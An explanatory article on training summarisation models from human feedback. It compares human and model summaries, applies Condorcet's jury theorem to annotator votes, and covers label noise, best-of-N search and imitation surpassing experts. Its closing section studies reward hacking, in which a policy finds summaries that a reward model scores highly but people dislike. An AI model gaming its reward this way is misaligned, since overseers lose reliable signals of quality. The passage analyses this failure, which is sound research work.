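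The study is also relevant to the "invented" facts in the CNN and Daily Mail highlights. Liu and colleagues used four automatic methods to check the claims in each summary. When claims were checked against the source text alone, the human summaries of research papers scored 0.689 and the models averaged about 0.74. When web searches were also allowed, the human summaries scored higher than the models', because the human writers had often added correct background for a general audience. OpenAI's annotators had only the article, so they were in effect applying a test that counts such helpful background as an error.

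Several things limit the result. The models mostly wrote one summary from one prompt, and asking them to list the key claims first lowered the human win rate on informativeness from 71% to 66%. Newer models have come out since. The annotators were also selected. The researchers kept the 167 of 787 applicants whose ratings tracked those of experts, and later excluded anyone who drifted too far from the rest. The gap also depends on the length of the source. For research papers, AI judges scored the human summaries 0.18 higher on informativeness for the shortest third and 0.54 higher for the longest. Reddit posts are far shorter than any of these papers, so models may well match careful writers there.

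Experts writing in their own field did about as well as one model and better than two others. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists each answered one clinical question in 200 to 300 words with citations. Three older models (Anthropic's Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) answered the same questions from abstracts in the medical database PubMed. Each specialist then judged the four answers to each of five questions that other specialists had answered, without being told who wrote which answer.

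The specialists preferred the expert's answer in 26 of 50 evaluations, about twice what random choice among four would give. But Sonnet did not score significantly lower on any measure. Sonnet and the experts scored almost the same on correctness (9.12 and 9.14 out of 10), and the experts' lead in usefulness, 8.14 to 7.34, narrowly missed statistical significance. With only ten questions, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The specialists also identified the human author 64% of the time, so some may have favoured an answer because they recognised a colleague's style.

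### Summaries that doctors write at work

Models do better against text that doctors produced during ordinary work. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) compared the one-sentence patient summaries that open emergency notes with versions written by GPT-4o. Across 99 visits, emergency physicians preferred the model's sentence in 50.5% of cases and the doctor's in 38.4%, and rated the rest equal. When ties are excluded, they preferred the model's sentence in 56.8% of cases, but the margin of error includes an even split. The model had a clearer lead in the ratings, such as 4.18 to 3.40 out of 5 for accuracy.

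The comparison was slightly unfair to the doctors. Emergency physicians are interrupted 12 or 13 times an hour, by one estimate that Golchini and colleagues cite. The reviewers also saw only the earlier patient records that the model had worked from, so they could not confirm correct details that a doctor might have learned by speaking to the patient. These details are similar to the extra facts in the news highlights. The researchers removed 12 cases in which the doctor's sentence gave a different main complaint from the one supplied to the model, but smaller mismatches could remain.

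For longer hospital documents, the results are closer. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026), Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues had clinicians at a Dutch hospital rate 292 pairs of discharge summaries without knowing which came from GPT-4o. The doctors' summaries were more complete and the model's more concise, and both had a median total score of 14 out of 15. However, both reviewers said they would trust the doctor's summary in 95.5% of cases, compared with 85.3% for the model's, and both rejected nine of the model's summaries. The model had more of the failures here, which the median does not show, whereas in OpenAI's news test a few bad reference summaries had lowered the human average.

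*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025) measured how much editing summaries needed. Physicians revised summaries of 100 hospital stays to meet a quality standard, changing an average of 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of other physicians' text. This is good evidence that the model could save work, but a busy doctor's draft is weak evidence of what doctors can do with more time.

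### Earlier tests against stronger writers

The view that models had caught up with people comes partly from Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues' *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023). Like OpenAI, they found the standard news references poor. Annotators judged 84% of the CNN and Daily Mail references faithful to the article, but only 37% of those in XSUM, which uses the opening bold text of BBC stories as summaries. The best model, an instruction-trained version of GPT-3 called Instruct Davinci, reached 99% and 97%. Showing it five XSUM references as examples reduced its faithfulness to 77%.

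Zhang and colleagues then paid six freelance writers $4 an article to summarise 100 news stories in about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. The model always wrote more than requested, so they asked it for 25 words to match the lengths. The freelancers' summaries averaged 53.2 words and the model's 52.0. Annotators judged 93% of a sample of the freelancers' summaries faithful, a much higher share than for the original references, but lower than for the model's summaries.

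Six evaluators compared 100 pairs of summaries blind and split evenly overall between the freelancers' and the model's. They barely agreed on which summaries were better, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each evaluator had a fairly stable preference, but the preferences differed and cancelled out. One evaluator had been one of the freelancers and had paraphrased heavily like the rest of them, yet chose the model's summaries, which copied much more, 57% of the time. The even split shows that neither side was clearly better for everyone, not that readers found the summaries interchangeable.

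In medicine, the best-known early result is from *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen and colleagues, 2024), which adapted eight models to summarise four kinds of text: radiology reports, patients' questions, progress notes and doctor-patient conversations. Ten physicians compared the best models' summaries with those of medical experts for completeness, correctness and conciseness. They rated the model's summary equivalent in 45% of cases, better in 36% and worse in the remaining 19%. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* cautions that this result may not carry over to discharge reports, where the evidence is more mixed, which fits what Mehri and colleagues found.

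Matching human-written summaries was much harder for whole books than for Reddit posts. A year after the Reddit project, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written summaries and comparisons to summarise books (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). The model summarised short sections of a book, then summarised those summaries, and so on until one remained. Annotators could judge each step without having read the whole book. The final summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books.

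The model's summary of *Frankenstein* shows how this could go wrong. Logan Zoellner, another commenter on LessWrong, called it extremely accurate but "not what the book is about", because it lists events and misses the moral about a scientist who meddles with powers he cannot control. The summary is also not very accurate, since it has Mary Shelley, the novel's author, rescue a stranger from a drifting sledge and omits that the stranger is Victor.

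## When does combining many annotators give a better judge than one person?

When several annotators vote on the same pair of summaries, the majority is a better judge than one of them if one summary really is better, each annotator picks it more often than not, and their mistakes are largely independent. OpenAI's panel votes improved on a single annotator by about as much as these conditions predict. The pooled reward model, trained on tens of thousands of separate choices, judged about as well as a single annotator and probably not as well as a panel.

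### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose an odd number $n$ of judges choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each judge picks the correct option with probability $p$, and one judge's mistake makes no other judge's mistake more likely. The majority is then correct with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

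Here $k$ is the number of judges who are right, and $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick which $k$ they are. For three judges the formula reduces to $3p^2 - 2p^3$. If each judge is right 60% of the time ($p = 0.6$), a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75% and a majority of 101 about 98%. Adding judges makes the majority more likely to be right when $p$ is above one half, and less likely when $p$ is below one half.

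Adding two judges to a panel can change the result only if the panel was split by a single vote and both new judges vote against its majority. If each judge is independently right with probability $p$, the majority in such a split is also right with probability $p$. The new judges then correct a wrong result with probability $(1-p)p^2$ and overturn a right one with probability $p(1-p)^2$. With $p$ at 60%, these are 14.4% and 9.6%, so adding the judges makes the panel more accurate on balance.

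The same assumptions determine how far to trust a particular vote. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that a majority is correct once the votes are in:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid d) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{d}}$$

The probability that the majority is right depends only on the margin $d$, not the number of voters. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, a 3–0 result is right 98% of the time, but a 2–1 result is right only 80% of the time, the same as one annotator's choice. By this formula, the 4–3 vote on the two wedding-dress summaries was also no more reliable than a single vote. When the first two annotators on a panel of three agree, the third cannot change the outcome, so asking the third only after a disagreement gives the same decisions with an average of about 2.3 votes per pair.

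### Do the conditions hold for summaries?

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. Stiennon and colleagues used their own judgement as that answer. If two summaries just suit different readers, a vote still shows which is more popular, but there is no correct answer against which to measure its accuracy.

OpenAI's annotators beat chance on average. Stiennon and colleagues report agreement rates from about 65%, for the weakest annotators on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the best on the easiest. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that even when annotators are not equally good, the probability that their majority vote is correct approaches certainty as the group grows, if their errors are independent and their average accuracy is above one half.

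In a small panel, weaker annotators can make the majority vote less accurate than the best annotator alone. If one annotator is right 85% of the time and two others 65%, their majority vote is right 81% of the time. Giving reliable annotators more weight can help. In simulations of robot training with crowds of 7 to 15 users, *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) found that weighted votes usually produced better results than either a simple majority or any single user.

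Independence is the hardest condition to meet, because judges' votes can be correlated even if they never talk to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that this happens whenever something influences several voters at once, such as misleading evidence or a shared way of thinking. OpenAI's annotators read the same posts and had learned the task from the same instructions and feedback. They could also discuss difficult comparisons in a chat room, so some may have influenced each other directly.

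One could try to restore independence by considering each kind of pair separately, such as pairs in which the more fluent summary contains a plausible invented detail. The annotators' votes on those pairs might well be independent, but most annotators might also believe the invented detail, and then a majority vote does worse than one person. The encyclopedia describes this as a tension between independence and competence. Sorting the cases more finely makes it more plausible that the votes are independent, but less plausible that judges beat chance in every group.

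Suppose annotators are right 85% of the time on 90% of pairs and 40% of the time on the other 10%. One annotator is then right on 80.5% of all pairs and a majority vote of three on 88%, but no panel, however large, can exceed 90%. For similar reasons, the encyclopedia rejects the conclusion that huge groups are infallible and defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable.

Correlated errors can remove most of the benefit of combining judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested panels of nine AI judges on 1,000 items. The researchers estimated each judge's error rates separately for easy, medium and hard items, then simulated 10,000 rounds of independent voting on each item. The real panels were less accurate than the simulated ones. Because the simulation already accounted for difficulty, the gap came from judges sharing more mistakes than difficulty explained.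 The nine judges were worth about two independent votes, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.44 under the standard formula for averaging equally correlated measurements.

### OpenAI's vote of three

Data from Stiennon and colleagues provide a small test of the theorem. On training comparisons that enough annotators had judged to form panels, the most common choice of three annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single annotator.

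If the researchers were always right, each annotator's accuracy would be 72%, and the theorem would predict 81% for a vote of three. The actual gain was five points, not the predicted nine, which would suggest that annotators often made the same mistakes.

However, the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so they cannot always have been right. Let $a$ be the probability that a researcher picks the better summary. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

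$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.73, \qquad \text{so } a \approx 0.839$$

An annotator who is right with probability $b$ agrees with a researcher in the same two ways:

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b) = 0.72, \qquad \text{so } b \approx 0.824$$

A vote of three such annotators is right 91.8% of the time. Its predicted agreement with a researcher is 0.839 × 0.918 + 0.161 × 0.082, or 78%, close to the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues observed. The researchers' own mistakes made the vote look less useful than it was, since even a judge who was always right would match a researcher only 84% of the time.

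The calculation mixes figures from different subsets. The researchers' 73% comes from comparisons of summaries by the 1.3-billion-parameter imitation model, while the other rates come from the wider training data. The 73% figure also has a standard error of 4 points, but using 69% or 77% instead only changes the prediction to 77% or 79%, respectively.

A more serious simplification is the assumption that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that some pairs were so clear that everyone chose correctly, and the rest were toss-ups. Annotators would still disagree often, but voting would not raise their agreement with researchers, because a majority vote on a toss-up is as random as a single vote. The five-point gain suggests that many pairs were between clear and toss-up, with a better summary that a single annotator could easily miss.

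"Right" in this calculation means only the answer towards which researchers and annotators both lean, so any shared bias counts as accuracy.

### The reward model against one annotator and a panel

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often judges agreed on pairs of summaries from the same model, so no judge could do well just by recognising the better system. The table shows how often a researcher or annotator agreed with another annotator, with the larger reward model, and with a panel of at least three annotators. The figures after ± are standard errors.

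| Whose choice | Source of both summaries | One annotator | Reward model, 6.7B | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Imitation model, 1.3B | 77.7% ± 2.1 | 78.0% ± 3.9 | 84.4% ± 3.3 |
| Annotator | Imitation model, 1.3B | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 70.8% ± 1.8 | 74.4% ± 2.0 |
| Annotator | Imitation model, 6.7B | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 73.1% ± 2.9 |
| Annotator | Feedback policy, 6.7B | 60.4% ± 5.9 | 62.3% ± 2.1 | 66.0% ± 7.6 |
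| Annotator | News imitation model, 6.7B | 66.9% ± 4.3 | 66.5% ± 1.3 | 74.5% ± 6.8 |

The reward model predicted another person's choices about as well as a single annotator did. Its score was within about two points of the annotator's in every row, sometimes above and sometimes below.

The panel led the reward model in every row, but no single lead is conclusive. With researchers as the standard, the lead is 6.4 points with a standard error of about 5. In the next row, it is 3.6 points with a standard error of about 2.7. Averaging the four annotator rows, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a lead of about 3.9 points with a standard error of 1.9. The panel was therefore probably the better judge, and Stiennon and colleagues interpret their results the same way.

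The second row gives another check on the theorem. If two annotators agree 68.6% of the time, each is right about 80% of the time under the earlier assumptions. A majority vote of three should then be right 90% of the time and agree with a fourth annotator 74.4% of the time, which is exactly the observed rate. The exact match is partly luck, since the error is 2 points and some panels had more than three members.

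The researcher row is harder to interpret, because annotators agreed with researchers more often (77.7%) than researchers agreed with each other (73%) or annotators did (68.6%). If all three figures came from the same pairs, the simple model would predict about 71% agreement between annotators and researchers. Chance or differences between the sets of pairs must explain the gap between 71% and 77.7%, so the panel's 84.4% may also be slightly too high.

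### How one label per pair can still average out noise

A reward model can average out annotators' mistakes even when most pairs have only one label, because it applies what it learns from one post to others. For example, if 300 pairs each contain a summary that is worse because it leaves out the post writer's question, annotators who are right 82% of the time will choose the better summary in about 246 pairs and the worse one in about 54. A reward model that learns this pattern will prefer the better summary in all 300 pairs, including the 54 that were mislabelled. It in effect combines 300 annotators' votes on the pattern, although each annotator saw a different pair. This works only if the model learns the pattern instead of memorising individual labels. Memorisation is less likely when the model sees each comparison only once, as OpenAI's did.

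Random mistakes weaken a preference but do not reverse it. If a share $p$ of annotators would prefer A and a fraction $e$ of all labels are then flipped at random, the share of labels favouring A becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(1 - 2e)$$

Flipping 30% of labels shrinks an 80% preference for summary A to 62%, so a majority still favours A. The number of labels needed to detect the preference grows roughly as $1/(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the fraction flipped. At 30%, that is about six times as many as with no flipped labels.

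Experiments with artificial noise mostly support this. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) flipped labels in four preference datasets and found that reward models performed about as well as before until 30–40% of the labels were wrong. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The reward models followed the same scaling trend as with clean labels, though they fit it a little less closely, and the researchers suggest that more samples are needed for the noise to average out.

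Reward models are not always as robust to label noise as the flipping experiments suggest. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, fell from 0.843 to 0.757 when half the training labels were random. A random label is correct about half the time, so only around a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Accuracy fell more on reasoning and difficult chat questions, where the better answer is presumably harder to recognise from a general pattern.

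The added errors in all three experiments were random, but real annotators err more often on some kinds of pairs than on others. When most of them make the same error, the model learns it.

OpenAI's reward model was trained on about 65,000 choices, so it should have easily beaten a panel of three if noise were the only problem. On the comparisons in the table's second row, a judge who was always right would agree with an annotator about 80% of the time. The reward model agreed 70.8% of the time, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 84%, compared with 80% for one annotator and 90% for the panel. By this estimate, the panel's vote made about half as many errors as one annotator, and the reward model made about a fifth fewer. The reward model's accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, so it may have been no more accurate than one annotator.

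The reward model probably avoided many of the annotators' random errors but made mistakes of its own, because it had limited capacity and had seen few examples of many kinds of summary. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models with between 160 million and 13 billion parameters, using between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8 points.

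At those rates, closing the 3.6-point gap to the panel would take about ten times as many comparisons or a model four times as large. This estimate is rough because the two accuracies were measured on different pairs and the trends might not have continued. Still, the reward model could clearly have learned more from the annotators' choices.

### More pairs or more votes?

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI preferred to cover more pairs of summaries rather than collect three votes on each pair. They saw that training the reward model on the majority choice would give it more reliable labels. But another vote costs about as much as a new pair, since a new annotator has to read the post either way and a model can produce new summaries cheaply.

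A rough calculation supports their choice. Write $x = 2p - 1$ for how far an annotator's accuracy is above chance, on a scale from 0 to 1. The value of a label for training grows roughly as $x^2$, for the reason given above. A vote of three replaces $x$ with $(3x - x^3)/2$, so compared with a single label it is worth

$$\left(\frac{3 - x^2}{2}\right)^2$$

times as much. For annotators who are right 82% of the time, this is about 1.7. It rises to 2.25 as their accuracy falls towards chance but never reaches 3, which is what the vote costs.

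With three votes per pair, OpenAI would have had the equivalent of about 36,000 single labels instead of 65,000. At 1.1 points per doubling, the reward model would have been about 0.9 points less accurate. The difference is small and the estimate is crude, so only a direct comparison could settle the question. Stiennon and colleagues did not report one, but they found that leaving out low-confidence labels made the reward model worse, which also suggests that quantity mattered.

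In research on other kinds of labelling, *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) concludes that when examples are cheap and labels expensive, labelling many examples once is better than labelling a few repeatedly, provided that workers' quality is above a threshold.

*Quantity vs Quality* (2022) makes the best case for repeated labels. The researchers trained two neural networks on the same repeated labels, giving one network every label separately and the other only the majority choice for each example. The second network did better in all their settings, apparently because it did not have to learn to ignore the wrong labels. Because the set of examples was fixed, the experiment shows that voting can be a good use of repeated labels, but not that collecting them is better than labelling new examples. The researchers note that different examples might have helped more.

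*How many labelers do you have?* (2022) gives theoretical support for keeping every label, even repeated ones, as long as the model represents uncertainty well enough. Majority votes make preferences look stronger than they are. If 70% of annotators prefer the fuller of two summaries, a vote of three picks it 78% of the time, and a very large panel picks it almost always. A reward model trained on the large panel's votes would score the fuller summary as if nearly everyone preferred it, although 30% do not. This matters for summarisation because the policy is trained on the size of the score, not just on which summary ranks higher.

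Adding more comparisons does not always improve a reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) added 12 million unchecked comparisons to a smaller starting set and got almost no improvement. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 290,000 carefully selected pairs, beat the best earlier open model with 70 billion. Researchers trained and monitored the annotators who made OpenAI's 65,000 comparisons, so the case for collecting one label per pair may not extend to unchecked data.

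Training on one label per pair is still common. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses a dataset with four judgements of each pair, two from experts and two from ordinary crowdworkers, but trains on one chosen at random to imitate typical practice and keeps the majority vote for testing. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), developers differ widely in how many annotators they use and how they combine the answers, and their technical reports often explain these choices only partly or not at all.

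Some pairs can receive more votes than others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method's statistics, treats choosing the pair and choosing the annotator as a single design problem. A second vote would then go to pairs where the model is likely to learn the most from it. However, even seven votes left the answer in doubt for the wedding-dress summaries, so a close split is not always a reason to collect more votes.

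The best balance between labelling more items and collecting more labels per item also depends on what the labels are for. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved that the best way to find the more accurate of two classifiers on a fixed budget is to collect one label for each of many items. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, reached almost the opposite conclusion for tests that take human disagreement into account. They found that 1,000 ratings or fewer in total could be enough for a reliable comparison, but the design that needed the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item.

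*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that more raters are needed once the analysis accounts for each rater's habits across items. The best number of raters rose from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset and from 40 to 100 on the DICES dataset.

These results are compatible because they concern different aims. Dorner and Hardt assume that each item has one correct label and that disagreement is error, which averages out across items. Pandita and colleagues want to know how opinion is divided on each item, which requires more than one rater per item. OpenAI's design suits the first aim. Because most pairs have only one label, the data can show which summaries people tend to prefer, but not whether a second annotator would have agreed on any particular pair.

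## How can a model write better summaries than the people it learned from?

A model can write better summaries than the people it learned from because people can often recognise a better summary than they would write themselves, and a model can produce far more candidates than a person would draft. Combining many judgements makes the choice among candidates more accurate, but it helps only when there are several candidates to choose from. The method has a limit, because a long enough search through the candidates finds summaries that the reward model scores highly but people dislike.

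OpenAI's policy learned first by imitating Reddit users' summaries and then from annotators' choices between summaries. The claim that it writes better summaries than the people it learned from is well supported only for the Reddit users, since it was probably only about as good as paid writers.

### Judging is easier than writing

Some problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. A standard example is finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route by following it, but finding one in a large network can take an extremely long time. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap.

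Recognising a better summary also seems easier than writing one. Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to improve summaries with small edits. Their larger reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people did (84.1%). When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model picked the correct version 97.2% of the time. So a model no larger than the policy could recognise many improvements, though this doesn't show that writing them would have been harder.

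Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, used the Reddit summaries to study why training a policy through a reward model usually works better in practice than training it directly on the comparisons. This is puzzling because a reward model cannot contain more information than the comparisons used to fit it, so direct training should work at least as well. They proved that, under idealised conditions, the two methods lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of preferences.

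To find out why, Swamy and colleagues trained both kinds of model from the same checkpoint, using the same comparisons and optimiser. They found evidence against several explanations, including that using a reward model merely keeps the policy closer to its starting point or allows learning from a wider range of data. The best-supported explanation was that a good judge is simpler than a good writer, and so easier to learn from a limited number of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that some simple judge would rate best. They say they cannot conclusively rule out the other factors.

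*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) complicates this account. A policy trained directly on comparisons can also act as a judge, since its probabilities imply a score for every text. Such judges are often less accurate than ordinary reward models. The paper proves that they don't have to learn to write good answers in order to recognise them, which had been suggested as a reason for their lower accuracy. In its experiments, models learned to check Hamiltonian cycles accurately but still could not produce them. A single network can therefore judge well without being able to write well, but this gap does not by itself explain why separate reward models are often more accurate.

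Larger models may benefit more from the gap. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses pairwise judgements to train models on tasks such as fiction, where answers can't be automatically marked right or wrong. The trained models' win rate against their own starting versions rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. This would be expected if the gap grows with size, but larger models might also learn more from any kind of feedback.

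The closest evidence on human judges comes from a 2023 experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which training on workers' choices between summaries led to better results than imitating summaries the same workers had written. But a reward model trained on those choices picked from 64 candidates, so part of the advantage came from having many summaries to choose from.

### Searching through many candidates

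The simplest search is best-of-N sampling, which generates N summaries from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. The model does not change, so any improvement must come from choosing among its summaries.

Selection still changes which summaries readers see. Researchers measure the size of this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log probability ratio that also appears in the penalty on OpenAI's policy. For best-of-N it is

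$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

To derive the formula, let $u$ be the share of the model's possible summaries that score lower than a given one. For a random summary, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$, the density at $u$ is $N u^{N-1}$, because any of the $N$ candidates could be the best and the other $N-1$ must score lower. Selection therefore multiplies a summary's probability by $N u^{N-1}$. The log of this factor is $\log N + (N-1)\log u$. For the best of $N$, $\log u$ averages $-1/N$, which gives the formula.

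The distance is 1.8 for 16 candidates, 3.2 for 64 and 6.6 for 2,048, the largest number of candidates Stiennon and colleagues tried. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula in general gives only an upper bound. For example, if a model always writes the same summary, choosing the best of 16 copies changes nothing, so the true distance is zero.

OpenAI's larger policy ended up at a distance of 14, which best-of-N would reach only with about 3.3 million candidates. Stiennon and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved further from the starting model than best-of-N did for the same average reward, so this distance doesn't show that it searched as thoroughly as best-of-N would with that many candidates. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the largest possible increase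 in reward at each distance. On the Reddit task, best-of-N came close to this limit throughout, while proximal policy optimisation and direct preference optimisation (DPO) fell well short. But at the largest distances, best-of-N needed almost 10,000 candidates per post, which is impractical for everyday use.

The gain from searching through a model's summaries depends on the measure used to choose among them. Stiennon and colleagues chose the best summaries from the same 1.3-billion-parameter imitation model using either ROUGE, which measures word overlap, or a reward model. With ROUGE, annotators' preference for the chosen summaries peaked earlier and at a much lower level. The model and search method were the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the measure.

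### How the judge and the search multiply

Suppose the quality of a model's summaries follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. With a perfect judge, the best of 16 summaries is on average 1.77 standard deviations better than a typical one. Real judges are imperfect. If a judge's scores also follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of $\rho$ with quality, the expected gain is

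$$\text{gain} = \rho \times m_N$$

where $m_N$ is the gain with a perfect judge. A summary that scores two standard deviations above average, for instance, is expected to be only $2\rho$ standard deviations better, because part of its high score is luck. The table gives the gain in standard deviations of quality.

| Candidates | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.8 | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
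| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 1.41 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 1.41 | 1.87 | 2.34 |

A model can learn to write better summaries than a person from that person's judgements alone, even if they are not an excellent judge. If the person's own summaries are one standard deviation better than the model's, and their judgements have a correlation of 0.6 with quality, the candidate they judge best out of 16 will on average be slightly better than what they would write.

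Combining judges raises the correlation with quality. If three judges each have a correlation of 0.6 and their errors are independent, their average score has a correlation of 0.79. With 16 candidates, this raises the gain from 1.06 to 1.40, about as much as one of these judges would achieve with 64 candidates. Because the effects of the correlation and the number of candidates multiply, combining judges doesn't account for a fixed share of the gain. A better judge increases the gain more when there are more candidates, and has no effect when there is only one.

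The same model gives a rough idea of what combination was worth in OpenAI's project. If quality and scores are normal, two judges with correlations $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ choose the same summary with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(\rho_1\rho_2)}{\pi}$$

On pairs from the smaller imitation model, annotators agreed with each other 68.6% of the time, with the reward model 70.8% and with a panel 74.4%. These rates imply correlations with quality of about 0.74 for one annotator, 0.82 for the reward model and 0.93 for the panel. Choosing each judge's favourite of 16 candidates would then raise quality by 1.31, 1.44 and 1.65 standard deviations respectively. The reward model's gain would be only about a tenth larger than a single annotator's, and the standard errors on the agreement rates are large enough to account for that difference. "Quality" here includes any bias the annotators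 shared.

So pooling probably helped the model write better summaries than the Reddit users by producing an automatic judge about as good as one person, rather than a much better one, that could score a million summaries during training. A few comparisons would not have been enough. In later OpenAI experiments on general instructions, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reward models of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022).

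### Beating the experts by imitating them

A model can also surpass its teachers without any judge. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied models that only imitate. If $k$ experts contribute equally to the training data, a perfect imitator learns the average of their behaviour:

$$\bar f(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x)$$

Here $f_i(y\mid x)$ is the probability that expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$. Sampling from this average gives the average of the experts' rewards, so it can never do better than the best expert.

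Lowering the sampling temperature changes this. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses each answer with the probability it learned, while near 0 it almost always chooses the most probable one. Suppose that in a chess position four players in ten would find the best move and the other six would each make a different mistake. The imitator would find the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1 and almost every time near 0. Low temperature acts as a vote among the experts, so the reasoning is similar to that behind Condorcet's theorem. Zhang and colleagues proved that an imitator beats every expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always choosing the most probable answer would also beat every expert.

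Researchers tested this with chess models of 50 million parameters, trained on games from the website Lichess. Each model's training data included only games by players below a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with rating limits of 1,000 and 1,300 both played at a level of around 1,500. The model with a limit of 1,500 did not surpass the players it was trained on.

Lowering the first model's temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of its moves that the chess program Stockfish rated best from 22.6% to 29.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that the vote removes occasional blunders.

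The vote works only if the experts make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a chess player rated 1,000 is roughly a 1,500 player who makes random errors, but that the gap between 1,500 and 2,000 players can't be explained this way. In line with this, they found less variety in the moves of the higher-rated groups. The votes can also come from one person. The researchers proved that an imitator can surpass a single expert whose mistakes are random, because it can average over that person's many answers.

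A follow-up study, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), used invented facts and trained a model on text from 100 simulated experts who each knew only 20% of them. At a temperature of zero, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. The experts' errors were scattered over many wrong answers, so the right answer was usually still the most common. In a pairwise comparison, however, every mistaken vote goes to the same summary, so annotators who were right only 20% of the time would elect the worse one.

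Abreu and colleagues note that real non-experts often share misconceptions, and a vote doesn't help when they do. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, because better-informed answers then dominate the data on each topic. It can also sometimes combine facts that no single expert knew all of.

OpenAI's results suggest that this kind of imitation did not make its summariser better than the Reddit users it learned from. Its imitation-trained models already used low temperature, but even one with about 13 billion parameters lost most of its comparisons with the users' reference summaries. A vote over words may be less useful for summaries than for chess moves, because two good summaries can share few words.

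In reward modelling, annotators vote on finished summaries instead of writing them, so a search guided by the reward model can find a summary that none of them would have written. Zhang and colleagues explicitly exclude training on human feedback from their study, and they stress that the effect they describe only removes errors and is not evidence of new solutions.

### When the search goes too far

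In the worked example, more candidates always help. When Stiennon and colleagues tested over-optimisation (also called reward hacking), the summaries first improved and then became worse, until higher reward model scores went with lower human preference. In the most extreme case for which they show samples, the distance from the starting model was 250, compared with 14 for the final larger policy.

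Ordinary noise in the reward model's scores cannot explain the decline in quality. Gao and colleagues show that if the errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, a higher score always means higher expected quality, although the improvement is smaller than the increase in score. For quality to fall, the largest errors must be concentrated among the highest-scoring summaries.

A rare flaw in the reward model can make a large search worse than no search. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 contains something that the reward model scores above every normal summary, although that candidate is three standard deviations worse than average. If the reward model's scores otherwise have a correlation of 0.6 with quality, choosing the highest-scoring candidate improves quality by an average of 1.0 standard deviations with 16 candidates and 1.1 with 64. With 1,000 candidates, there is a 63%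 chance that at least one has the flaw, and the average result is 1.2 standard deviations worse than with no search.

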